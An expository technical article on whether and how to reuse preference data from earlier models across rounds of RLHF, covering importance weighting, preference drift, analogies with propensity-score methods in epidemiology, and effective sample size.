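# Reusing preference data from earlier models in repeated rounds of RLHF

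## How preference logs from earlier models come about, and what can be done with them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its answers. Developers usually do this in rounds, collecting choices, training a new model on them, and then collecting choices between the new model's answers for the next round. Each round leaves records about a model that is no longer in use, and a developer starting the next round has to decide whether to use them as they are, give some more weight than others, or discard them. Old records can be misleading about the new model's answers, which is a problem of bias, or contain almost no information about them, which is a problem of coverage. Correcting the bias does not fix poor coverage, because it adds no information about the new model's answers.

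### One round of RLHF

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. The developer first needs a language model that can follow instructions. That model then writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Each record in the preference log contains the prompt, the responses and the person's choice. The person only compares the responses with each other, so the chosen one may not be good, and all of them may be wrong.

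The developer next trains a reward model, which reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$. People gave choices and no numbers, so training needs a rule that turns scores into choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

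Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of 1 gives the first response a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable, which comes to minimising, summed over the log, the loss

$$\ell_i(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{c,i})-r_\theta(x_i,y_{r,i})\big)$$

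where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one.

In the third step the developer changes the language model itself. Reinforcement learning calls the model a policy, written $\pi(y\mid x)$: a rule that gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty holds the policy near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one it started from:

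$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over responses sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response is under the new policy than under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the new policy is penalised for moving away from the reference. The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from the earlier policy's responses. Its scores become less reliable as responses differ more from those, and optimisation readily finds responses that score too high. This leads to what the literature calls overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while people's opinion of the answers stalls or falls. Because the KL penalty keeps the new policy close to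 the reference, it also limits how outdated the log can become in one round.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the separate reward model. The penalised objective above has an exact solution, and in that solution the reward of a response equals $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, call it $h(x,y)$, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, the prompt term cancels. What remains is the reward model's loss with $h$ in place of the score, and since $h$ is built from the policy's own probabilities, lowering the loss trains the policy directly:

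$$-\log\sigma\big(h(x_i,y_{c,i})-h(x_i,y_{r,i})\big)$$

Standard DPO generates no new responses during training and learns about preferences only from the logged pairs, so their age matters at least as much as it does for a reward model.

### How the log grows

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) gives the repeated procedure as an algorithm. It begins with a policy $\pi_0$. In round $k$, the latest policy, $\pi_{k-1}$, generates two responses to each prompt, and a judge labels the pairs. The labelled pairs form batch $k$. The developer combines this batch with the earlier ones by some rule, trains a reward model on the result, and optimises the policy against that reward model to get $\pi_k$. By the third round, the log holds batches of responses from $\pi_0$, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Each of these is the logging policy for its own batch. The target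 policy is the newer model whose responses the developer now wants to judge or improve.

How quickly an old batch of preference data stops resembling the current policy's outputs depends partly on where each round of training starts. A developer can start every round from $\pi_0$ or from the latest policy; Wolf and colleagues study both options and a blend of the two. If every round starts from $\pi_0$ and is penalized for moving away from it, all the policies stay near $\pi_0$. If each round starts from the previous policy and the penalty is measured from there, the distances between successive policies can add up.

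Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data vendor as weekly deliveries over six weeks. The first weeks are spent on calibration, and the buyer should expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. An old batch can be worse than a new one because the annotators were still learning the instructions, regardless of which model wrote the responses. Practitioners also use "on-policy" more loosely for preference data, where it often means data from the current family of models, than in reinforcement learning, where it means data from the most recent version of the policy.

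Developers have reason to reuse old comparisons because new ones are expensive and slow to get. Lambert estimates that one human comparison in 2026 costs about \$1 or more, sometimes above \$10 per prompt, and that a small six-week contract costs around \$500,000. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons cost between \$100,000 and \$1 million, and developers pay again for each new round of collection. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of collection. Vendors also schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a team can't order labels on the day a new model is ready.

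The case for keeping an old preference log applies mostly to human labels. Labels from an AI judge cost less than a cent each, so a developer content with them can have new pairs judged for almost nothing and has much less reason to reuse old ones. But Lambert finds that AI labels have not replaced the more expensive human ones. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias.

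### What a developer can do with an old batch

Nearly every option amounts to a choice of weights $w_i$ in the reward model's loss, $\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$. Several of them use the density ratio, or importance weight: the probability of a record under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive it for comparisons. The probability of a whole record is a product of four things: the chance of the prompt, the chance of each response, and the chance that the person chooses as they did. The first and last are the same above and below the line and cancel, which leaves

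$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_{c,i}\mid x_i)\;\pi_{\text{new}}(y_{r,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y_{c,i}\mid x_i)\;\pi_{\text{log}}(y_{r,i}\mid x_i)}$$

If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write the first response and three times as likely to write the second, the record gets a weight of 6. The cancellation assumes that prompts come from the same mix as before and that people judge a given pair the same way they used to. A real log can break either assumption, and $\rho_i$ does not correct for changes in people's judgement over time (preference drift).

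With $K$ for the current round and $k_i$ for the round in which record $i$ entered the log, the options are these:

- Pool everything, so that each record counts once whatever its age: $w_i=1$.
- Weight by the density ratio, so that the old log resembles, on average, one the target policy would have produced: $w_i=\rho_i$.
- Truncate, which means setting every weight above a limit $C$ equal to $C$: $w_i=\min(\rho_i,C)$.
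- Trim, which means removing the records whose weight is extreme: $w_i=\rho_i$ if $\rho_i\le C$, otherwise $0$.
- Weight by age, with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each round that has passed: $w_i=\gamma^{K-k_i}$.
- Keep only the newest batch: $w_i=1$ if $k_i=K$, otherwise $0$.

Some of these methods turn into others as their parameters change. As $C$ grows, truncation becomes full weighting. Age weighting is the same as pooling at $\gamma=1$ and keeps only the newest batch at $\gamma=0$. Ackermann and colleagues mention another adjustable method, the flattened weight $\rho_i^{\eta}$, where $\eta=0$ gives pooling and $\eta=1$ gives the full ratio. Wolf and colleagues add a fixed-size version of pooling that draws a subset from each batch, because the compute needed to train a reward model on the whole log grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

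Age and density ratio measure different things. A first-round record can have a ratio near 1 if the new model would still write both responses, but age weighting would discount it. However, age is a crude proxy for everything that changes between rounds, including annotators and instructions, while the ratio depends only on what the models write.

### The same problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists who work from hospital records face a similar difficulty. The records show what happened to patients under the treatments their doctors chose, but the epidemiologists want to know what would have happened under a different practice, such as giving everyone the drug. Hurwitz, Rathnayaka and colleagues (2024), in *Propensity Score Methods for Confounding Control in Observational Studies of Therapeutics*, explain the standard remedy for studies of COVID-19. Doctors tend to give the more intensive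 treatment to patients at higher risk, so a plain comparison of treated and untreated patients is misleading. In inverse probability weighting, the analyst therefore estimates each patient's propensity, the probability of receiving the treatment given that patient's characteristics, and weights treated patients by $1/\text{propensity}$ and untreated patients by $1/(1-\text{propensity})$. A patient who had a 5% chance of getting the drug and got it counts as 20 patients, because 19 out of 20 similar patients did not get it.

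These weights are simple importance weights. If the practice were to treat everyone, each patient would get the drug with probability 1, and $1/\text{propensity}$ is that probability divided by the patient's probability of getting the drug in the hospital. For any other practice, the numerator is the probability of the treatment under that practice. The density ratio above has the same form, with one factor for each of the two responses.

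The method needs a condition called positivity: everything the target requires must have had a non-zero chance of being observed. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* gives the general version, for any target practice. In the terms of a preference log, it reads

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)>0\;\Longrightarrow\;\pi_{\text{log}}(y\mid x)>0$$

The requirement applies in only one direction, so responses that only the old model would write do no harm in the log, apart from the money spent on them. A violation is structural if the chance was exactly zero, in which case, as *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* points out, a larger sample cannot help. It is practical if the chance was positive but tiny. Weighting still works in theory then, but Hurwitz and colleagues warn of very large weights and imprecise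 estimates, partly because the data are not informative about patients whom doctors rarely treat. The broader term is overlap, the extent to which two distributions assign probability to the same outcomes.

| Study of past treatments | Preference log |
|---|---|
| Patient, with recorded characteristics | Prompt |
| Treatment | Response (in a comparison, a pair of responses) |
| Outcome | The person's choice |
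| Propensity | Logging policy's probability of the response, given the prompt |
| Target population, under the practice the study asks about | Target policy, on the prompts of interest |

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) also draws this parallel, but treats the labeler as the patient, and the prompt and both responses together as the treatment. The table's arrangement is more useful for questions about reuse, because a policy picks a response after seeing a prompt much as a doctor picks a drug after seeing a patient. But the paper's arrangement makes it easier to see a problem with preference data. When people write their own prompts, the kind of person judging is correlated with the kind of text being judged. In the paper's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do.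 A ratio of response probabilities cannot separate the labeler's influence from the text's.

Hurwitz and colleagues show that hospitals used the antiviral remdesivir more during the Delta wave than before or after it, while the virus, patients' immunity and the rest of their care were also changing. Inverse probability weighting estimates the drug's average effect over the whole period, which may differ from its effect on today's patients. Similarly, if preferences have drifted, an old log may misrepresent current preferences, however well the weights match its responses to the current model's.

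### Where the parallel strains

An epidemiologist has to estimate propensities from the records, using a statistical model that may be wrong, and can never confirm that the model includes every reason behind the doctors' choices. A developer who kept the old model can instead compute the logging probability by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the response. Ackermann and colleagues build their method on this calculation. The advantage depends on someone having saved the model and its sampling settings. Even then, the computed probability is slightly off. Lambert notes that generation and training software can assign different probabilities with identical parameters, and that small differences per token compound over thousands of tokens.

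The comparison with a drug study fits less well when it comes to the number of treatments. A drug study has two arms, or a handful, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Language models give each of these responses a probability above zero, because the function that produces their output probabilities (the softmax) never returns exactly zero. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the condition on support is met. This is formally true, but in practice the log contains almost none of the responses the new model will write, and for long responses the weights can become enormous.

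Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a condition, latent positivity, under which an old preference log can be informative about responses that never appear in it. They suppose that people's preferences depend only on certain underlying features of a text, such as its length, tone and correctness. The log then needs to contain every combination of those features, but not the texts themselves. This is weaker than requiring the exact texts, which would make every old log worthless. An old log may still lack some combinations. If the old model was formal whenever the topic was professional, its log cannot be used to separate the effect of tone from that of topic, and the log does not cover a new model that writes casually about work.

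### Two meanings of "trimming"

Papers on extreme weights use "trimming" for two different operations. In *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting* (Lee, Lessler and Stuart, 2011), it means lowering the large weights. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* also uses it this way, setting the largest 1% of weights to the 99th percentile. In *Bootstrap vs asymptotic variance estimation when using propensity score weighting*, it means excluding subjects whose propensity lies outside set thresholds. The usage to follow is that of *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, which calls capping a weight "truncation" and removing the record "trimming".

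The machine learning term "clipping" is also ambiguous. Lambert's table of correction methods for reinforcement learning sorts them by whether they "clip" or "drop" a token whose ratio falls outside the bounds. The table lists truncated importance sampling, with a cap of 2, under "clip". It lists PPO, the algorithm behind much of early RLHF, under "drop", although PPO's operation is usually called clipping.

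A truncated record stays in the training set with less influence than the density ratio would give it, whereas trimming removes the record and so changes what the analysis estimates. Hurwitz and colleagues object that dropping patients by their propensity leaves an "obscured target population", because the estimate then describes only the patients who remain, and it is hard to say who they are.

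## When old comparisons bias a reward model

An old comparison remains valid evidence about what people want if they would still make the same choice between the same two responses, even if the developer has since replaced the model that wrote them. Old comparisons bias a reward model in two situations. First, the reward model may be too simple to fit all of people's preferences at once, so what it learns depends on which pairs dominate the log. Second, people's judgements may have changed since the developer collected the comparisons. Importance weights can correct the first problem but not the second.

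### Why a correctly specified model needs no weights

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs to a model change between training and use but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is a person's choice between them. A new policy produces different responses, so the inputs shift, but the relation stays the same as long as people judge any given pair as they did before.

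Take one pair, and let $p$ be the probability that a person prefers the first response. If the reward model puts the first response ahead by $d$, its expected loss on the pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(d)=p$. Now suppose that a single setting of the parameters gives $\sigma(d)=p$ for every pair. That setting minimises the loss on each pair separately, so it also minimises every weighted sum of those losses. Pooling, full weighting and truncation then all lead to the same reward model, provided the log is large and varied enough to determine the parameters.

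When the model is misspecified, no parameter setting fits the truth everywhere, and the weights on the training examples determine where the model makes errors. Hidetoshi Shimodaira worked this out in 2000. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) summarises the result and gives the example of fitting a linear model when the truth is quadratic. Without weights, maximum likelihood finds the line closest to the truth on the training inputs, which can be very different from the best line for the inputs the model will see in use. With density-ratio weights, it finds the best line for the inputs seen in use.

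### The length example

A toy case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that people care only about the length $L$ of a response, on a scale from 1 to 5, and that the true reward is $-(L-3)^2$, so 3 is ideal. Of the 1,000 comparisons in the log, 990 are between lengths 1 and 2, and 10 are between lengths 4 and 5. The target policy is wordier and would produce the first kind of pair 10% of the time and the second kind 90% of the time. People prefer 2 to 1, and 4 to 5, with probability $\sigma(3)$, or about 95%.

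Suppose the reward model is linear, $r(L)=bL$. Both kinds of pair differ by one unit of length, so the model must assign the longer response the same probability of winning, $\sigma(b)$, in both. If the choices match their expected proportions, the longer response wins $0.99\times0.953+0.01\times0.047=94.4\%$ of the logged comparisons, and the best fit is $b\approx2.8$.

The importance weights are $0.10/0.99=0.101$ for the short pairs and $0.90/0.01=90$ for the long ones. After weighting, the longer response wins only 13.8% of the time, and the slope becomes $-1.8$.

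| Reward model | Fitted score | Chance that 2 beats 1 | Chance that 5 beats 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $-(L-3)^2$ | 95% | 5% |
| Linear, unweighted | $2.8L$ | 94% | 94% |
| Linear, full weights | $-1.8L$ | 14% | 14% |
| With a squared term, unweighted | $6L-L^2$ | 95% | 5% |

The unweighted linear model has an average loss of 2.49 on the pairs the target policy would write, compared with 0.40 for the weighted model and 0.69 for random guessing. A policy trained on the unweighted model would keep lengthening its answers, which are already too long.

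However, the weighted model is accurate only for responses like those of the policy it was weighted for. It gets the short pairs badly wrong, and a policy trained on it would shorten its answers past the ideal length of 3, down to 1. The developer therefore has to recompute the weights as the policy changes.

Adding the squared term removes the bias. With $r(L)=aL+bL^2$, the short pairs require $a+3b=3$ and the long pairs require $a+9b=-3$, so $a=6$ and $b=-1$. This is the true reward plus a constant. Because the model now has the right form, it needs no weights, but it still needs the ten long pairs. If the log held only short pairs, $a=3$ and $b=0$ would fit just as well, and the reward would again increase with length without limit. This calculation uses expected proportions. With only ten long pairs, estimates from a real log would be much noisier.

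### The argument that unweighted reward models are inconsistent

Ackermann and colleagues apply Shimodaira's result to RLHF. They study a single round, in which the policy moves away during training from the model that generated the log, but the argument also applies to a log from several rounds ago.

Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward model parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the logging policy, and let $\theta^*$ be those with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the current policy, which the reward model now has to score. Ordinary training approaches $\theta^\circ$ as the log grows. By definition, $\theta^\circ$ cannot do better than $\theta^*$ on the current policy's pairs. If it does worse, more data from the logging policy will not close the gap, because that data only brings the estimate closer to $\theta^\circ$. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent.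 When the policy is trained on rewards from this model, training is not guaranteed to reach the best policy, even with unlimited data.

The argument depends on the paper's stated assumption that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the human reward. If one did, $\theta^\circ$ and $\theta^*$ would describe the same preferences and there would be nothing to correct.

Their remedy is to weight each record's loss by its density ratio $\rho_i$, which makes the expected loss equal to the one on the current policy's pairs. They also bound how far the result can be from the best one. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no single loss exceeds $C_\ell$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the excess loss on the current policy's pairs is at most

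$$W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_N+C_\ell\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\right)$$

Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the class of reward models can fit random noise, and it shrinks as the number of records $N$ grows. With no shift, the same bound holds with $W=1$. In the length example, $W$ is 90. Because the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, the developer would need 8,100 times as many records to bring it back to its value without shift. This is a worst case, and actual errors may be far smaller, but it shows that removing the bias can require much more data.

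The paper also gives an upper bound on how much worse the unweighted model can be than the weighted one, and this bound does not shrink to zero as the log grows. That alone does not prove that the gap lasts, since an upper bound can be loose, but the gap does last in the length example.

Ackermann and colleagues note that a consistent reward model does not guarantee that RLHF reaches the best policy. In principle, they would also have to retrain the reward model after every policy update, but this takes too much compute, so they retrain at intervals. In their experiments, which used heavily flattened weights, the corrected reward models led to better policies than standard RLHF.

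The correction needs the weight's denominator as well as its numerator. Weighted Preference Optimization, a 2024 variant of DPO, multiplies each record's loss by the new policy's probability of the two responses but does not divide by the old policy's. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is a proper correction only if the old policy wrote every response with equal probability. In the length example, it would give the short pairs a total weight of $990\times0.1=99$ and the long pairs $10\times0.9=9$. The slope would be about 2.0, which still has the wrong sign. Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless call the method a reasonable choice for a developer who no longer has the old model.

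### Preferences that no single score can reproduce

Unlike a straight line, a large neural network can represent most rewards, but the Bradley–Terry rule that turns rewards into choices can still be wrong. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that if people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting reward depends on which policy wrote the training pairs.

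They give an example with three people and three responses, A, B and C. From best to worst, one person ranks them C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Each person's ranking is consistent, but a majority of two to one prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores for the three responses can match all three of these majority preferences.

Suppose the old model wrote A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Nearly all the informative comparisons involve A. People usually prefer C to A and A to B, so the best-fitting reward scores C about 0.96 higher than B. It predicts that people prefer C to B 72% of the time, but they actually prefer B to C two to one. If the old model had favoured B, A would score highest and C lowest. Neither more data nor a larger network would help, because the problem comes from giving each response a single score. Density-ratio weights would at least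 give the best compromise for the current policy.

Munos and colleagues propose a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a person prefers the first. With perfect representations and unlimited data, this probability does not depend on where the responses came from. They conclude that in repeated rounds a developer can keep a preference model and add new data to it, but a reward model needs "complete relearning". Their theorem supports a weaker claim, that a reward model has this problem only where preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry. They acknowledge that a preference model trained on finite data will be less accurate where the log has few pairs. In the length example, people follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and a pairwise model given only the difference in length would fail just as the linear reward does.

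### Whether weights affect a large network at all

One harmless reason weights may make little difference in a large network is that there is less bias to correct. Gogolashvili and colleagues note that a model with more capacity can come closer to the true function, so it behaves more like a correctly specified one. But they also prove, for kernel ridge regression, a flexible method, that misspecification can persist. If the true function has a jump and the model can only produce smooth functions, the function it converges to still depends on the weights.

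The second reason is that the weights may have little effect on the trained network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class against the other by ratios of up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs (passes over the data) they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, with each model's label decided by majority vote over nine runs. For comparison, runs that differed only in their random starting point gave the same label 78% of the time.

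The cause is the logistic loss, which reward models also use. Once a network classifies a training record correctly by a margin $m$, the loss on that record is roughly $e^{-m}$. Weighting the record by $w$ changes the loss to $we^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$, so a weight of 90 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.5. If the network can fit every record, training keeps increasing the margins, and a fixed 4.5 matters less and less. For linear classifiers, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains the intuition that a weight of 3 is the same as including a record three times, and copies of a point do not move that boundary.

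Later work narrowed the finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that a linear classifier on separable data approaches the same boundary whatever the weights. But it does so extremely slowly, at a rate of $1/\log t$ after $t$ training steps, and the weights affect its path. When no linear boundary can separate the data, the weights still determine part of the solution. Wang and colleagues attribute the weights' fading effect to the loss function rather than the size of the network. When they replaced the exponential tail of the loss with one that falls off as a power of the margin, the weights regained their effect. With weights applied to both, the new loss beat the usual one by up to 9% in test accuracy.

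None of these experiments used a reward model, and Byrd and Lipton gave each class a weight instead of weighting each record by a density ratio. How far the result applies to reward models depends on whether they can fit every choice in the log. The model in the length example can't, because the same two lengths come up 990 times and people choose the shorter one in about 47 of them. But almost every pair of texts in a real log is unique, so a large enough network could memorise even the unusual choices. Byrd and Lipton ran a similar test, flipping 5% of the training labels, and the effect of the weights still faded.

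But the effect of the weights takes a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the more heavily weighted models needed over 100 epochs to settle, compared with the usual three or four epochs of training. Developers commonly train reward models for about one epoch, so weights should still have an effect there. However, the size of that effect depends on when training stops and how strongly L2 regularisation penalises large parameters, and developers usually set both for other reasons. Byrd and Lipton also found that leaving out some of the records of one class changed the network's predictions even where weighting did not. A developer who wants the log to resemble the target policy's outputs may therefore do better to sample records in the right proportions than to multiply their losses by weights.

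### Changes that the density ratio does not correct

Because the density ratio depends only on what the models write, it leaves several other changes between rounds uncorrected.

Old comparisons bias a reward model most directly when people's preferences drift. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) points out that standard preference training assumes preferences stay the same, which becomes less plausible the longer a developer collects data. Suppose that in the length example people come to prefer shorter answers, so that the ideal length falls from 3 to 2. The model with the squared term still recovers an ideal of 3 from the old log, with or without weights. It predicts that people prefer length 3 to length 2 73% of the time, but the true figure is now 27%. This error comes entirely from the outdated choices in the log. *Right Now, Wrong Then* proposes a version of DPO that discounts older records,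 which only helps if the log also contains newer ones.

New guidelines or new raters can have the same effect immediately. If a developer tells raters to stop rewarding confident guesses, the correct label changes for some old pairs but not others. An age discount handles this badly because it lowers the weight of all old records by the same factor, including those that are still correct. Even a small change in the mix of raters can matter. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of raters of nearly equal size who disagree about three responses. If one group makes up slightly less than a third of the raters, the policy with the highest reward always gives the first response. If that group grows to slightly more than a third, the highest-reward policy always gives the second, even though no individual rater has changed their mind.

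Users also adapt their prompts to the model they have. People who found the old model bad at arithmetic may have stopped asking it for any, leaving few such prompts in the log even if the new model will get many. A developer could in principle add a second ratio, for the probability of the prompt, but would have to estimate it, since nobody knows how likely a user is to write a given prompt.

Conversation histories pose a related problem. In a long chat, the "prompt" for the last comparison includes earlier replies by the old model. The new model might not have written them, and the conversation might never have reached this point. The full density ratio needs an additional factor for each of those replies:

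$$\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is an earlier reply and $h_t$ the conversation before it. If the new model is half as likely as the old one to have written each of four earlier replies, the record's weight falls by a factor of 16. This extended ratio is correct if users react to a given reply as they did before, but it makes the weights more extreme.

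Changed judgements do more damage than adapted prompts and old histories because they bias even a perfect reward model. Adapted prompts and old histories alter the inputs, and a correctly specified reward model can still be accurate if the same kinds of people are judging and the log covers the new inputs.

### The causal assumptions behind preference data

The condition about "the same kinds of people" comes from causal inference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list three assumptions under which the choices in a log show what a person would choose if shown any given pair:

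- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that prompt and those responses.
- Unconfoundedness: which texts a person sees is unrelated to what that person would prefer.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses had some chance of appearing.

If all three assumptions hold, the share of people who chose a response in the log equals the share who would choose it if a researcher assigned the pair at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that weaker assumptions may also be enough.

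They also tested what happens when latent positivity, the weaker condition on the features of a text, nearly fails. They scored responses for truthfulness and instruction-following, then built training sets in which the two scores were more or less strongly correlated. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar pairs fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the correlation ran the other way, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A reward model can therefore remain almost as accurate on held-out records from the old log but become much less accurate on responses from a new model that combines the features differently.

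Unconfoundedness fails when people write their own prompts. To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset in which some prompts ask for help and others try to elicit harmful answers, with every pair of responses judged for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied how often the prompt type matched the judge's aim. When it always matched, all three of their reward models stayed below 55% accuracy on mismatched pairs, close to guessing. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatches. It also rose when the model had a separate output for each aim, and again when training discouraged the model from encoding which aim a record came from. These models were given each judge's aim, which real logs rarely include.

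A log built up over several rounds has the same structure, with the round in place of the judge's aim. In each round, raters saw only the current model's responses and followed the current guidelines. If the win rate of cautious answers differs between the first and third rounds, the cause could be the answers, the raters or the guidelines, and no weighting of the existing records can separate these causes. To separate them, someone has to judge old pairs under the new guidelines.

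### Judging old pairs again

Laboratories face this problem when they change assays, the tests that measure substances in a blood sample. If a laboratory switches assays during a series of vaccine trials, later results may differ from earlier ones even if the vaccine works just as well. The standard remedy is a bridging study, in which the laboratory measures the same samples with both assays.

For a preference log, the equivalent is to have current raters judge a random sample of old pairs under current guidelines. At the prices Lambert gives, 1,000 pairs would cost roughly \$1,000 to \$10,000, a small fraction of the price of a new batch. Some disagreement with the old labels would occur even without drift. In the length example, two people who judge the same pair under the same rules agree only 91% of the time. A fair baseline is the rate of disagreement between raters who judged the same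 pairs in the same round.

If the disagreement is no higher than that, the developer can reasonably treat the old choices as current. If it is concentrated in certain kinds of pairs, such as medical questions or refusals, the developer can have those judged again and keep the rest. A bridging sample provides no information about responses that only the new model writes, so it doesn't improve coverage.

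*Application of Causal Inference to Establish Assay Effect* (Adani, Noirjean and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to manage without a bridging study. The drug company GSK had changed the assay that measures antibodies in trials of its meningococcal vaccine, and nobody had run such a study. The researchers, all GSK employees, pooled eight trials to estimate how much the new assay had changed the results. For serogroup A, one group of the bacteria, they had 366 participants measured with the new assay and 2,440 with the old one. The two sets of people were very different. Of those measured with the old assay, 79% lived in the United States and 73% were under 18, compared with 10% and 23% of those measured with the new one.

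They estimated each participant's probability of having been measured with the new assay, given age, sex, race and country, and compared two ways of weighting by it. With inverse probability weights, the new assay gave antibody levels 11.1 times as high as the old one (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 19.3). With overlap weights, which give the most influence to people who could have been in either group, the ratio was 6.8 (5.1 to 9.1). Part of this difference arises because the two methods describe different populations. For serogroup C the estimates were 2.9 and 1.1, and neither clearly differed from no effect.

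Preference logs often share two limitations of this case. First, for serogroup A, the laboratory had changed the bacterial strain along with the assay, so the researchers could estimate only the combined effect. A developer who changes raters and guidelines in the same round likewise cannot separate their effects afterwards. Second, each trial had used only one of the two assays, so the researchers had to assume that nothing else about the trials affected the results. They did not test for unmeasured differences between the groups. Measuring the same blood samples with both assays would have made that assumption unnecessary.

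## How little of an old log covers a new model's responses

An old log may contain almost nothing like what the new model writes, even if people still judge every pair as they used to and importance weights correct for the differences between old and new responses. In theory, positivity holds, meaning that the old model could have produced any response the new one can. But small differences between the models at each token can add up to a very large difference over a whole response, and a few records then receive nearly all the weight.

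### How small differences per token add up

A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of a response is a product over its $T$ tokens:

$$w(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

*VESPO* (2026), a study of training on responses from earlier checkpoints, notes that the variance of this product grows exponentially with length. The weight of a comparison is two such products multiplied together.

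The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The value of $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of records when all weights are equal, and 1 when one record has all the weight. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses $n_{\text{eff}}$ to monitor reinforcement learning on slightly outdated responses. According to the paper, a weighted average is roughly as noisy as a plain average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ fresh samples.

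Its size follows from the KL divergence if the logarithm of the weight is normally distributed over the logged responses, with variance $s^2$. Weights average 1 over the logging policy's responses, which forces the mean of the log-weight to be $-s^2/2$. The KL divergence between the two policies is then $s^2/2$, in either direction. The average squared weight is $e^{s^2}$, so in a large log the effective share is

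$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\approx e^{-s^2}=e^{-2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

For two responses sampled independently to the same prompt, the log-weights add, the variance doubles, and the share becomes $e^{-2s^2}$.

A divergence of 0.01 nats per token is small (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). At that divergence, the new model typically raises or lowers a token's probability by about 14%. Over 200 tokens, the divergence adds up to 2 nats, so $s^2=4$.

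| Tokens per response | KL divergence per response | Effective share, single responses | Effective share, pairs | 100,000 comparisons count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 37% | 14% | 13,500 |
| 100 | 1 | 14% | 1.8% | 1,830 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.8% | 0.034% | 34 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.034% | 0.00001% | less than 1 |

At the prices Lambert gives, 34 fresh comparisons would cost between \$34 and \$340.

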